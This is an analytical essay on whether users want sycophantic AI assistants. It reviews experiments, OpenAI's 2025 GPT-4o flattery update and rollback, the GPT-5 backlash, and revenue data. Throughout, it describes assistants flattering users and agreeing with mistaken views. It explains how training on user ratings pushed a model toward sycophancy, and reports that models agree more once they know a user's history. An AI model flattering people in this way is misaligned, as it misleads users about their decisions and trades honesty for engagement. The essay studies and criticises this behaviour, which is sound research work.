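Conlon and Schwardmann's comparison of 102 other models runs up to September 2026 and includes GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5.1. All 102 gave more supporting than opposing considerations. None was as sycophantic as the researchers' specially instructed chatbot, and about three-quarters were less sycophantic than their ordinary one. The earliest models were somewhat less sycophantic than later ones. There has been no significant trend since 2024, although newer models would probably supply more agreement if users wanted ever more of it.

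This is better evidence about economic decisions than about quarrels or grief, because the models were responding to the experiment's own tasks. In 27% of cases, the reply contained no identifiable argument for either side, and the researchers counted it as evenly balanced. A lack of growth in sycophancy doesn't show that users are content, because companies may be limiting it for other reasons.

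Conlon and Schwardmann also found no sign that people seek advice where assistants mislead them most. Participants were more keen to consult the chatbot on complex decisions and questions with a right answer, and less keen to consult it on moral questions. Outside the laboratory, though, many people ask AI such questions. Cheng and colleagues cite a survey in which nearly half of American adults under 30 had asked it for relationship advice.

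### Critics in other experiments

In an experiment published online in *Computers in Human Behavior* in October 2026, Braden Hall and William Hart asked 438 people to choose a romantic or relationship problem they cared about and discuss it with one of three chatbots. One chatbot validated the person's view, one challenged it, and one was a popular model with no special instructions. This description comes from a Korean article, *맞장구치는 AI를 고르는 건 사람이다* (roughly, "It is people who choose AI that agrees"; Lee, 2026).

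People liked the validating chatbot more than the challenging one, enjoyed the conversation more and were more inclined to use it again. Those who talked to the challenging chatbot felt they had learnt more, wrote longer replies and explained their thinking in more depth. People liked the popular model about as much as the validating chatbot and engaged with the problem about as deeply with either.

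Hall and Hart didn't test whether participants learnt anything. People may write more when challenged because they are defending themselves, and Lee notes that the experiment didn't measure whether they later made better decisions. But if people know they learn more from a critic and still prefer to return to the flatterer, telling them that criticism is good for them may not change much.

Trying the alternatives doesn't seem to change most people's minds either. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* reports that 54.6% of the 500 people who talked to all three kinds of assistant chose to continue with the sycophantic one. The paper's test statistic implies that the other two got 25% and 20% of the choices, so at least a fifth of people chose the challenging assistant, a substantial minority that an average rating would hide.

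People who chose the sycophantic assistant tended to say it understood them best and was easiest to talk to. They were no more likely than the others to say it gave the most useful advice. People who chose the challenging one were more likely to say its advice was the most objective.

People may also dislike a critic that objects to everything but accept a fair account of the other side. *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* (2026) compared chatbots that reinforced people's opinions, opposed them or took a balanced position. Participants trusted the opposing chatbot (average trust 4.56) significantly less than the reinforcing one (5.17) or the balanced one (5.49).

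Some of them still praised the opposing chatbot's reasoning. A few found it pushy or rigid, and one thought it unreliable because "it changed its opinion to mine when I questioned it once". A candid adviser should change its mind when it hears a good argument, but not just because someone questions it.

On technical problems, people hardly seem to notice sycophancy. In *Invisible Saboteurs* (2025), 24 novices worked on machine-learning problems with two chatbots, one more sycophantic than the other. They rated the two about equally helpful, reliable and enjoyable. One participant noticed that the less sycophantic chatbot gave more warnings about mistakes while the other "just validated my ideas", but thought their own wording of the questions might have caused the difference.

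Another participant proposed a mistaken theory about one of the problems, and the less sycophantic chatbot disagreed. The participant kept believing the theory and gave the chatbot a low reliability rating. This is one person's response in a small study, but it is what happens when people judge an adviser by their own mistaken beliefs.

### How the results fit together

Cheng and colleagues meant a different level of agreement by "sycophancy" than Conlon and Schwardmann did, so the two studies don't necessarily conflict, although the first seems to show that people want sycophancy and the second that they don't. Cheng and colleagues' sycophantic assistant endorsed users about as often as leading commercial products do. Its nearest equivalent in Conlon and Schwardmann's study is the ordinary chatbot, not the one with extra instructions to support the user.

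Cheng and colleagues compared assistants that agreed with users a normal amount to assistants that disapproved. They left out a neutral assistant because people often read neutral replies as approval. Conlon and Schwardmann compared a normal amount of agreement to a higher amount. People can, without contradiction, prefer ordinary assistants to critical ones and see no benefit in further flattery.

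| Study | Subject | What people compared | Measure | What they preferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | Quarrels | Agreement or disapproval | Ratings and stated intentions | Agreement |
| Hall and Hart | Relationship problems | Validation, challenge or a popular model | Ratings and stated intentions | Validation, with the popular model close to it |
| *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* | Topics participants chose | Sycophantic, neutral or challenging | A choice after trying all three | Sycophantic, for 54.6% |
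| *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots* | Online discussion | Reinforcing, balanced or opposing | Ratings of trust | Balanced or reinforcing |
| *Invisible Saboteurs* | Machine-learning problems | More or less sycophantic | Ratings | Neither |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | Mostly economic decisions | Ordinary or more sycophantic | Ratings and a choice with consequences | Ordinary, slightly |

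Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to users' "bliss point", the amount of validation they like best. Hall and Hart's results fit this, because the popular model did about as well as the validating one and better than the critic. But the novices in *Invisible Saboteurs* didn't mind less sycophancy. They may have cared mainly about solving the problem, or they may not have noticed the difference.

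The subject of the conversation probably matters too. Criticism of how someone treated her sister reflects on her character, whereas a correction to her tax estimate may save her money. Conlon and Schwardmann included moral decisions, and the ordinary chatbot narrowed the gap between opposing choices about as much in those as in other decisions. But sharing $3 with a stranger isn't much like a family quarrel, and they acknowledge that sycophancy could do more harm where people's identity is at stake.

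The difference between stated intentions and real choices seems less important. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants also gave extra sycophancy lower ratings for usefulness and enjoyment, even though they had no money at stake in those ratings. When people chose among three assistants they had tried, most favoured the sycophantic one, consistent with Cheng and colleagues' ratings. Still, none of the choices with consequences in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment included a critic, so someone who rates a critic poorly might still choose one before signing a lease.

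To settle the question, researchers could compare assistants ranging from constantly critical to constantly praising, using the same measure for both personal and practical problems. They should include an assistant that disagrees only when it has a good reason, since most of the critical assistants in these experiments had been told to object.

### Would people still want agreement if they knew the answer?

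Unlike a quarrel, the experiment that Caprini and colleagues planned could provide this test, because its questions have known answers. Their May 2026 registration describes the design but reports no findings.

Half of the 800 participants would answer English and maths questions like those in American college entrance tests, and the rest would answer questions about social groups, on topics where people often have false beliefs. The AI's answers are written in advance so that the researchers can control how often it agrees with participants. It agrees with 75% of correct answers, and with 45% of wrong answers for half of the participants and 25% for the others. Its accuracy is about the same for both groups.

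Suppose a participant chooses B and then learns that the correct answer was C. If the AI had said C, it would have been right but unwelcome. If it had said B or D, it would have been wrong, but B would have matched her own answer. If she gives an answer of B more stars than an answer of D, even though she knows both are wrong, she may like agreement for its own sake. But she may also find B more forgivable because she made the same mistake.

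Participants who rate answers before learning the truth are in much the same position as people who rate AI answers for companies. Lee cites 2023 research at Anthropic in which people sometimes preferred a well-written sycophantic answer to a correct one. Caprini and colleagues also planned to reward participants for accurately stating how likely they thought each AI answer was to be right. This would show whether participants gave agreeable answers more stars because they believed them.

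The star ratings also have consequences. Caprini and colleagues adapted a method from hiring research, in which employers rate invented CVs knowing that their ratings will determine which real candidates they meet. Participants are meant to rate each answer by what they would want from their own AI assistant. At the end, they predict their score on ten more questions, so the researchers can check whether an agreeable AI has made them overconfident.

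Participants would also bid for an AI that fits their ratings, but a high bid wouldn't necessarily show demand for candour. Someone who gave five stars to agreement would be bidding for an assistant that flatters her. To learn what candour is worth to users, the researchers would have to compare bids from participants like her with bids from those who gave five stars to correct answers that contradicted them.

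## What happened when AI companies made assistants more or less agreeable?

An AI company can change an assistant that hundreds of millions of people already use and see who comes back, whereas participants in a laboratory talk to one for only a few minutes. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, made such changes twice in 2025, and users complained both times. In April it released a version that flattered users more, and in August it replaced its default model with one that flattered them less.

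### More flattery and a quick retreat

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes what went wrong. Late in training, the model writes answers, reward signals score them, and the model becomes more likely to produce high-scoring answers. For this update, OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's replies. The company believes that this and other changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

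Some invented scores show how that can happen. Suppose a frank answer gets 8 out of 10 from the main signal and 5 from users, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If the main signal carries 80% of the weight, the frank answer scores higher, by 7.4 to 6.6. If the two signals count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 7.5 to 6.5, even though users like flattery no more than before.

OpenAI first tried the update in A/B tests, which give different versions to different people and compare the results. The small number of users who got it seemed to like it. Four OpenAI employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), for the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, that users had preferred this version's answers and were more likely to come back to it daily.

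Some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone thought it did too much to prolong conversations and gave too much praise. But OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, so these impressions were its only evidence against the good ratings, and it released the model.

Complaints began immediately. According to a Wall Street Journal story carried by To Vima, people baited the model into ridiculous answers. One user asked if they were among the smartest, kindest and most moral people ever to live, and ChatGPT replied that they "might actually be closer to that than you realize". OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day.

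People liked the update in trials but mocked it after release. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. People may enjoy praise at first but find it irritating after many conversations. The complaints also came from OpenAI's most vocal users, while the trials recorded what ordinary users did, and this may explain some of the difference. The update lasted only a few days, so we can't tell whether the average user would have tired of it.

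The increase in people coming back is stronger evidence than a rating, because they were deciding how to spend their own time. It seems to conflict with Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, in which extra sycophancy made people slightly less keen to use the same chatbot again. However, the April update also changed the model's memory and added fresher data, so people may have come back for those.

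ChatGPT was still sycophantic after OpenAI withdrew the update. The company went back to a version from March, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called "the last couple of" updates too sycophantic. People involved in training GPT-4o told the Journal that the company credited the model with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025.

Another Journal story, *Sam Altman’s Sprint to Correct OpenAI’s Direction and Fend Off Google*, explains part of the model's appeal. ChatGPT showed users pairs of answers millions of times a day, and OpenAI trained the model on their choices. Early versions trained heavily this way barely improved on internal tests of science and reasoning, but the story, reposted by Low (2025), describes the effect on daily users as a "wow" bump. So users were responding to something other than skill at hard problems, perhaps flattery, but perhaps a clearer layout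 or a friendlier tone.

### Less flattery and a protest

OpenAI made GPT-5 the default on 7 August 2025. This time it had scored answers for sycophancy during training and rewarded the model for avoiding it. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5* (2025) reports that sycophantic replies to prompts designed to elicit them fell from 14.5% to less than 6%. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that in early trials with real users, sycophantic replies were 69% less common than with GPT-4o for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

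Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Goldman (2025) reports in *GPT-5’s model router ignited a user backlash against OpenAI* that some had treated earlier models as therapists, friends or romantic partners. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* describes users who said they had cancelled their subscriptions in protest. Altman's posts, collected by Willison (2025), show that OpenAI agreed within a day to bring the model back.

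| Date | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August 2025 | Began replacing GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT |
| 8 August 2025 | Promised to bring GPT-4o back for subscribers to its Plus plan |
| 12 August 2025 | Announced that GPT-4o was back in the menu for all paying users |
| 29 January 2026 | Announced that it would retire GPT-4o |
| 13 February 2026 | Removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT but kept it available to developers |

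The protest is weak evidence that people wanted more agreement, because OpenAI had changed so much at once. It had withdrawn the older models without notice and introduced a system that chose which version of GPT-5 would answer each question. These changes disrupted routines that some people had built around particular models. The new system also failed for part of the first day. Altman said the failure had made GPT-5 seem "way dumber" (quoted in Willison, 2025). Developers complained about performance, which has little to do with flattery.

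### How many people still chose GPT-4o?

When OpenAI (2026) announced GPT-4o's retirement, it reported that only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day and that the vast majority of use had moved to GPT-5.2.

OpenAI didn't give the total that the percentage was based on, so it is unclear how many people it represents. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) puts the number at about 100,000, while the Journal says it could be hundreds of thousands. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the retirement.

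The percentage also understates how popular the model was among people who could use it. Only users paying at least $20 a month had access. If 5% of ChatGPT's users paid that much, 0.1% of all users would be 2% of those with access. They also had to select the model from a sub-menu for every new chat, so some people who liked GPT-4o slightly better may not have bothered.

Even so, the figure suggests that the August protest came from a small group with strong feelings. People who preferred GPT-4o only mildly had nearly six months to get used to its successors. OpenAI had deliberately made these more like GPT-4o, and said the protesters' feedback had directly shaped the personalities of GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. So the figure may be low partly because users could get what they had liked about GPT-4o from the newer models.

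Falling use was only one of OpenAI's reasons for retiring GPT-4o, so the retirement doesn't show that the model had become unprofitable. People briefed on the decision told the Journal that officials had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. By then OpenAI faced 13 lawsuits involving ChatGPT users who had killed themselves, attempted suicide, suffered mental breaks or, in at least one case, killed someone.

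### Did they miss the warmth or the agreement?

OpenAI said the paying users who wanted GPT-4o back liked its conversational style and warmth, and needed more time to move creative work to another model. A warm adviser can still disagree. According to LaMontagne in *AI Sycophancy*, researchers at MIT distinguish numerical sycophancy, in which a model moves its answer closer to what the user believes, from verbal sycophancy, in which it flatters or reassures. A homeowner might enjoy hearing that her research was excellent and still get an honest valuation of her home.

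Some of GPT-4o's admirers valued it for more than agreement. Brandon Estrella, a marketer in Arizona, told the Journal that the model had talked him out of a suicide attempt and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Anina Lampret, a former family therapist in England, said it had helped her feel affirmed and understood. That is closer to what critics mean by sycophancy, though a good human listener can have the same effect.

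People may also misjudge what they like. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, agreement made people more eager to return, but a warm tone made no clear difference. A user who says she misses GPT-4o's warmth may therefore miss being told she was right.

Soon after the protests, OpenAI tried to make GPT-5 warmer without making it more sycophantic. It added touches such as "Good question" and said that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy. In *Mob Rule and Sycophancy*, a discussion on the company's developer forum that includes the announcement, one person was already annoyed that "Great question!" had begun appearing in answers. OpenAI didn't publish figures on whether the friendlier version brought people back.

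A blind comparison removes two of the other explanations, attachment to a familiar companion and anger at losing it. Surge AI, a company that collects human ratings of AI models, had 490 evaluators compare GPT-4o and GPT-5 over 850 conversations without knowing which was which. They preferred GPT-4o in 48% of cases and GPT-5 in 43%, with 9% tied, a gap small enough that it could easily be due to chance. Surge AI described GPT-4o as "a sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as "a polite professional". The near-even result suggests that much of the anger in August came from losing a particular model, though paid evaluators may not value a confidant as a lonely user would.

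### Did less flattery mean fewer return visits?

OpenAI can compare how often people return to different versions of its assistant. When it launched GPT-5, it acknowledged that reducing sycophancy can sometimes lower user satisfaction, but said the change had come with other measurable gains. It reported how far sycophancy had fallen in early trials with users, but did not include return rates with those results.

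The best public clue is an internal message from October 2025, about two months after the release of GPT-5, in which the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, declared a "Code Orange". Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that he had warned that the company faced its greatest competitive pressure ever and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. An attached memo set a goal of increasing daily users 5% by the end of the year.

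The message shows that managers thought the less agreeable model was losing them users, or at least slowing growth. It doesn't show how many users they had lost, or why. The 5% was a target, and rivals were improving at the same time. GPT-5 also had a colder manner, and users may have minded that more than being contradicted.

OpenAI responded by making ChatGPT friendlier again and giving users more control over its personality. Altman said in mid-October that the company had mitigated the serious mental health problems, so it could relax its restrictions. Users could soon choose among personalities that included "friendly" and "candid". The number of people who picked each one would be useful evidence about demand, although someone could choose "candid" for its brisk tone and still resent being told she was wrong.

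People who keep returning to an assistant aren't necessarily better off for it. OpenAI's spokesperson, Hannah Wong, said the company tracks return visits because they show that users find ChatGPT useful enough to come back. But when researchers from OpenAI and MIT asked 981 people to use ChatGPT daily for a month, those who used it most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. People who were already struggling may have used it more, so the study doesn't prove that heavy use harmed them.

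The published accounts of both episodes describe users' first reactions to several changes made at once. A better trial would change only how often the model contradicts users with good reason, hold its skill and warmth constant, and follow users for several months, so that candid advice has time to prove right.

### How users try to correct sycophancy

Some people work hard to make their assistant disagree with them. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments that 54,014 users wrote on a Reddit forum about ChatGPT between July and December 2025.

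Users described testing ChatGPT for flattery by proposing bad ideas, asking the same question with a different slant, or comparing its answer with a rival chatbot's. One person who relied on ChatGPT for a startup deliberately suggested weak business logic, and it supported every suggestion.

Many users then wrote standing instructions telling ChatGPT to challenge them. Others removed clues about the answer they wanted. One suggested asking for the benefits and drawbacks of bananas, rather than saying that you felt ill after eating one and asking whether they are an allergen. But a good adviser would want to know that you felt ill. Some people skipped over the compliments in ChatGPT's replies, switched to another company's assistant or stopped asking for personal advice.

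These efforts are evidence of demand for candour, since writing instructions takes time and switching means giving up a familiar product. But we can't tell from the study how common that demand is. Noshin and colleagues estimate that about 8% of the discussions concerned instructions for reducing sycophancy, and they count 9.5% as negative about sycophancy and 10% as positive. Those figures come from counting words, and the search terms included "press", "letter" and "political", which could match unrelated posts. A count of emotional words also can't reliably distinguish praise for flattery from praise for a way to stop it.

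The sample isn't typical either. Noshin and colleagues note that Reddit users tend to be younger, more Western and more comfortable with technology than most people. People also post when they feel strongly, and the researchers searched for those who had noticed sycophancy or something like it. In *Invisible Saboteurs*, novices working on technical problems hardly noticed sycophancy. Users who are content with a flattering answer, or don't realise it is flattering, have little reason to write about it.

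The favourable posts help explain why companies can't please everyone with one level of agreement. Some people dealing with trauma or isolation said ChatGPT's affirmation had helped them recognise abuse or get through a crisis. Others feared becoming dependent on it. Even complaints about GPT-5 conflicted, as one user said it agreed with everything while others found it cold.

### What companies' rules and tests add

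OpenAI already had a written rule against sycophancy when it released the April update. Fortune reported during the withdrawal that the company's Model Spec, which sets out how its models should behave, told the assistant to be useful to people rather than flatter them or always agree. The rule covered opinions as well as facts. It had little effect on the decision to release the update because no release test measured whether the model followed it.

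After the withdrawal, OpenAI said it would add such tests and could block a release over a model's behaviour even when user trials looked good. Its rival Anthropic had developed an evaluation for sycophancy in 2022, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Noshin and colleagues report that Anthropic also advises users to avoid sycophantic answers by using neutral language, checking other sources, starting a new conversation and talking to someone they trust. Many Reddit users had worked out similar methods for themselves, but such methods help only people who want candour.

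OpenAI's figures for GPT-5 may overstate the improvement. The company trained the model to do well on a sycophancy score, and if it tested the model with a similar score, its figures would miss any catering that the score doesn't cover. Conlon and Schwardmann compared 102 models and found no significant trend in sycophancy since 2024. Both results can be right, because a model could stop flattering users and still give them mainly reasons to do what they wanted. OpenAI counted sycophantic replies to chat messages, while Conlon and Schwardmann counted arguments for and against a user's leaning, mostly on economic decisions.

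More of the companies' data may come out. In June 2026, 42 American states demanded records from OpenAI on how it keeps users engaged and handles sycophancy, according to eWeek's *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*. If those records include the A/B tests for GPT-5, they could show how many people stopped coming back when OpenAI reduced the flattery.

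## What do the human markets predict for candid AI?

Companies pay penetration testers to find flaws in their computer systems, while drivers avoid garages that fail their cars at inspection. Both kinds of bad news may be accurate, but the two customers are in very different positions. Such differences give us some basis for guessing where people will keep using an AI assistant that contradicts them.

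### When do critics keep their clients?

Critics should do best when clients soon find out who was right. This condition is based more on theory than on data, and a weak test with cancer patients didn't support it.

It also helps if a mistake harms the client. A car's fumes mostly harm other people, so its owner loses little by choosing a garage with lenient emissions tests. American boards had more to lose once shareholders could vote on executives' pay, and they became more willing to drop consultants when the chief executive was overpaid.

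Financially literate investors were harsher on views they disagreed with but harder to persuade with a weak case, so whether a client's knowledge helps or hurts a critic depends on whether the critic is right.

Finally, critics are more likely to lose clients who need a favourable verdict to show someone else, such as a worker who needs a sick note for an employer. The exception is when the person reading the verdict can recognise strict advisers and rewards clients who use them.

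No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so the entries below are judgements about typical cases.

| Use | Does the user soon learn who was right? | Does the user bear the cost of error? | Can the user judge the criticism? | Is there someone else to impress? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Often, by running the code | Mostly, or the employer does | Often | Sometimes a colleague who reviews the code |
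| Business analysis | After months, if ever | Partly, with the employer | Sometimes | Often a boss or board |
| Investing | After years | Yes | Rarely | No |
| Personal conflicts | Rarely | Partly, with the other person | Only from one side | Usually not |
| Reports for someone else | When the reader responds | Yes, if the reader is strict | Sometimes | Yes |

### Five predictions

The predictions below are inferences from the human markets about what would happen if a company randomly gave each user one of two assistants with equal skill and the same manner. The candid one would object when it had good reason, and the agreeable one would go along with the user.

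**Coding.** If an assistant warns that skipping a check will make a program crash when a file is missing, the programmer can test this by deleting the file. Other warnings, such as one about a security flaw, may take months to prove right. Criticism can also hurt programmers' feelings. *Engagement in Code Review* (2025) describes some who protect themselves from harsh colleagues by choosing whom to invite to a review. We infer that after three months, programmers with the candid assistant will give it at least as much work as those with the agreeable one give theirs. A clear drop in their use would prove this false.

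**Business analysis.** A manager who has decided to close a factory may not want an assistant that keeps pointing out the costs. But her employer buys the assistant and bears the loss if the decision is a mistake, much as an independent board hires the consultant who advises on the chief executive's pay. This suggests that managers will use a candid assistant less than a less candid one on plans they have already settled on, but that employers will renew its contract at least as often. The prediction fails if managers use it just as much on those plans, or if employers renew it less often.

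**Investing.** Stock-pickers in Schoar and Sun's experiment rated advice only slightly lower when it contradicted them, and most of the German brokerage customers who accepted free advice then ignored it. These findings suggest that candour about investments will raise or lower monthly renewals by less than one percentage point, because most users will neither resent a warning nor learn in time that it was useful. A larger change would disprove this prediction.

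**Personal conflicts.** Someone who is told that she was unkind to her sister may never find out whether that was fair, and if she ignores it, some of the harm falls on her sister. This suggests that after six months, people with the candid assistant will still bring it fewer quarrels than people with the agreeable one. If both groups bring the same number, the prediction is wrong. Experiments already point this way, but they measured ratings and intentions, and the critics in them had been instructed to object.

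An auditor's signed report contains the auditor's opinion, but the reader of a student's essay never sees what the assistant thought of it. The student can therefore want harsh comments in private and a confident essay to hand in. This suggests that people will ask for tougher comments when they expect a stricter reader, but will delete most of the assistant's caveats from the final version. The prediction is wrong if the expected strictness of the reader doesn't affect the comments people ask for, or if they keep most of the caveats.

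### What do people use assistants for?

Most use of ChatGPT on individual accounts has nothing to do with work. Social Media Today reports that OpenAI's 2025 study of 1.5 million conversations found that 70% of use was unrelated to work. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026) found that personal use made up 55% to 64% of conversations in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan, with coursework counted separately.

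*How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) reports that practical guidance is the largest category of ChatGPT use worldwide, at 28.8%. The category is too broad to match any one prediction. Much everyday guidance probably meets the conditions for candour quite well, since someone who ignores a warning about a recipe will learn whether it was right when they eat the meal. In the paper's own Australian sample, the share was only 14.7%, so estimates depend heavily on whose conversations researchers study.

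Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) classifies what people get from Claude in its chat and office-work products. Explanations were the most common (17% of conversations), followed by documents and reports (15%) and guidance (11%). Personal use rose from about 35% of conversations on weekdays to almost 50% at weekends, when people turned more to emotional support, medical questions and investment advice.

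The most relevant figures for the five uses come from different products and years, so they give only a rough idea of size.

| Use | Share of conversations or messages |
|---|---|
| Coding | About a sixth of Claude conversations, leaving out the separate coding tool Claude Code; 4.2% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study |
| Business analysis | Up to about 4% of ChatGPT messages in 2025 |
| Investing | No separate figure |
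| Personal conflicts | At most 1.9% of ChatGPT messages in OpenAI's 2025 study, which counted all relationships and personal reflection together |
| Reports for someone else | Up to 15% of Claude conversations |

The estimate for business analysis comes from the World Economic Forum's *This month in AI*, which reports that 14.9% of work messages were about making decisions or solving problems. Work messages were just under 30% of all messages, so these were about 4% of the total. That is an upper limit for business analysis, because some of the problems will have been technical or minor. The figure for reports is also an upper limit, because people write some documents only for themselves.

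The commercial case for candour is weakest in personal conflicts. These are a small share of what people discuss with ChatGPT, but it has so many users that the number of such conflicts is still large.

### Who pays for the answers?

Message counts understate the importance of coding and business use, because companies spend far more than the average individual. OpenAI's revenue reached $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, split about evenly between businesses and consumers, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *OpenAI第三季度营收首次达100亿美元，环比增长近50%* (2026). The article also reports more than 100 million paying users, which is roughly one in ten weekly ChatGPT users.

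Anthropic depends even more on business customers. Sacra's *Anthropic* (2026), an investment research profile, reports that 79% of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from usage charges and 21% from subscriptions. About 11,900 customers who each spent at least $100,000 over the previous year supplied 74% of that year's revenue. So the predictions about coding, business analysis and work reports probably cover most of Anthropic's income and about half of OpenAI's. The other two predictions mainly concern the consumer half of OpenAI's income.

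The person who signs a large contract usually isn't the person the assistant contradicts. This could protect a candid assistant, but charging by use could work against it. An assistant that talks a programmer out of a bad design uses less billable computing than one that builds the design and then rebuilds it. The seller's incentive resembles that of a doctor paid per treatment, though a customer with a six-figure bill has good reason to look for waste.

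Advertising gives a company a reason to keep free users coming back, but it is still a small part of OpenAI's revenue. Sarah Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, said in early December that ChatGPT's ads were bringing in money at a rate of $3 billion a year after Cyber Monday, up from $2 billion before the holidays (EconoTimes, *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate*, 2026). That is between 4% and 6% of OpenAI's total revenue, which was running at about $50 billion a year in November. Anthropic sells no ads (Rijo, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*, 2026).

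In April, OpenAI expected $2.5 billion from advertising in 2026 and $100 billion by 2030, Axios' *Scoop* (2026) reports. It looks certain to miss the 2026 figure, since advertising was bringing in money at an annual rate of only $1 billion at the end of August. If the later forecasts are closer, OpenAI's income will depend more on how often people return and on products they might buy. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) tells advertisers that people use ChatGPT while choosing software or planning a renovation, which is when a warning not to buy would be most useful.

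### Does cheap switching hurt critics?

If inertia is all that keeps clients with human critics, candid assistants should lose users faster, because changing chatbots is so easy.

Most people nevertheless stick to one assistant. Apptopia's *GenAI Chatbots* (2026) counted Americans who opened a chatbot's phone app at least five times in a month. In the second quarter of 2026, 86% of them used one such app, 11% used two and 3% used three or more. Apptopia also followed people who downloaded a rival app. In three of the four pairings, they then spent more time in their old app than before. In the fourth, ChatGPT users who downloaded Claude then spent 13.5% less time in ChatGPT.

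Surveys give a different impression because they count occasional use. In February 2026, Pew Research Center's *About half of U.S. adults now use AI chatbots* (2026) found that about half of adults used them. In another Pew table, the shares of adults who had ever used each of seven chatbots add up to 116%, so the average user had used more than two. PYMNTS's *ChatGPT Leads as Consumers Build Their Own AI Toolkits* (2026) concludes that people use different chatbots for different tasks. Apptopia's count also leaves out websites and assistants built into office software.

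Together, these figures suggest that most users have a favourite assistant and know where to find another. A single unwelcome answer probably won't make them switch, but they might take that one question elsewhere, or reword it and ask the same assistant again. Suppose an assistant objects to a bad plan 80% of the time, independently on each attempt. A user who asks three times has a 49% chance of getting at least one approval. Real answers from the same model will be more alike than that, which lowers the chance, but shopping for a favourable opinion is still easier than it has ever been.

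A user who doubts a warning can get an honest second opinion just as cheaply from a rival assistant or a search engine. Nearly all ChatGPT users also use Google, according to EMARKETER's *Google and ChatGPT's shared audience lets AI influence discovery without unseating search* (2026). This should help candid assistants on questions with checkable answers but do little for them when users ask about quarrels.

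Sacra reports that companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic, and shift work between them when a new release does a particular task better. These companies are paying for performance, so an AI that objects to bad plans should win business too if its objections improve the finished work.

### One adviser for a billion people

A blunt financial adviser needs perhaps a hundred clients, and can find them even if most people would dislike him. A company with one default assistant has to choose one level of candour for everyone. In one experiment, at least a fifth of people chose a challenging assistant. That share would give a human adviser more than enough clients, but it is a poor reason to change the default.

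Scale makes it easier for AI models to earn a reputation, though. Conlon and Schwardmann could put the same questions to scores of models, but nobody could test every financial adviser in Boston that way. An employer or regulator could use such tests to find a candid assistant before buying it, which clients of human advisers can rarely do.

An assistant that adapts to each user wouldn't need to be equally candid with everyone. It could learn that a user wants harsh criticism of her code but not of her poetry. It could also learn that she returns more often when it agrees with her. Shomik Jain and others collected two weeks of conversations from 38 people for a 2025 study, and found that models tended to agree with users more when they had access to this kind of history. The sample was small, but it suggests that adaptation currently favours telling users what they want to hear. Adaptation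 also makes public tests less informative, because a model that is candid with a new user may be less so with someone who has used it for a year.

Users quickly build up a history with an assistant. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) reports that people sent 50% more messages a day six months after signing up than at the start. Longer use gives a candid assistant more chances to be proved right, though an agreeable one can also learn more about what pleases the user.

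### Does criticism from a machine hurt less?

People might take criticism better from a machine, since it can't look down on them or gossip. The evidence is thin and comes mostly from comments in interviews and questionnaires.

In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students compared tutors they perceived as human and as AI. Five complained that a tutor had been too strict about wording. Two meant the AI, one meant the human and two meant both, so neither had a clear advantage.

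Criticism can upset people even when it comes only from an AI. Trainee counsellors in *Can LLM-Simulated Practice and Feedback Upskill Human Counselors?* (2025) felt discouraged when software found fault with most of their replies, and one felt that nothing was "ever going to be right for this AI". They mostly complained about how often it criticised them, which a more selective critic could avoid. In *What happens when reviewers receive AI feedback in their reviews?* (2026), an academic who had just finished a draft complained of the AI, "It's like a critic". Another read its comments but ignored them, and several found them too general to be useful.

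If users ignore a warning because it came from a machine, candour would be safer for the company, since they have no reason to leave. But they also get no benefit from the warning, so they have no reason to pay for it.

### What is a small change in renewals worth?

If 90% of an assistant's subscribers renew each month, one in ten leaves, so the average subscription lasts 1 ÷ 0.10, or 10 months. The invented figures below show how much a change of 1.5 percentage points in the renewal rate affects revenue per subscriber at $20 a month.

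| Monthly renewal | Average subscription | Revenue per subscriber | Monthly price that would bring in $200 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 88.5% | 8.7 months | $174 | $23 |
| 90% | 10 months | $200 | $20 |
| 91.5% | 11.8 months | $235 | $17 |

If candour cuts renewals to 88.5%, the company must charge 15% more to make up the loss, which may drive away more people. If renewals rise to 91.5% instead, it could charge 15% less and earn as much from each subscriber. We can't tell from the human evidence which would happen, and the effect probably differs between a programmer and someone who mostly discusses her marriage.

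A company could easily test this. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 90% and 88.5% at the usual significance level, it would need about 6,700 subscribers in each group. Most university laboratories could not recruit that many, but OpenAI has 100 million paying users.

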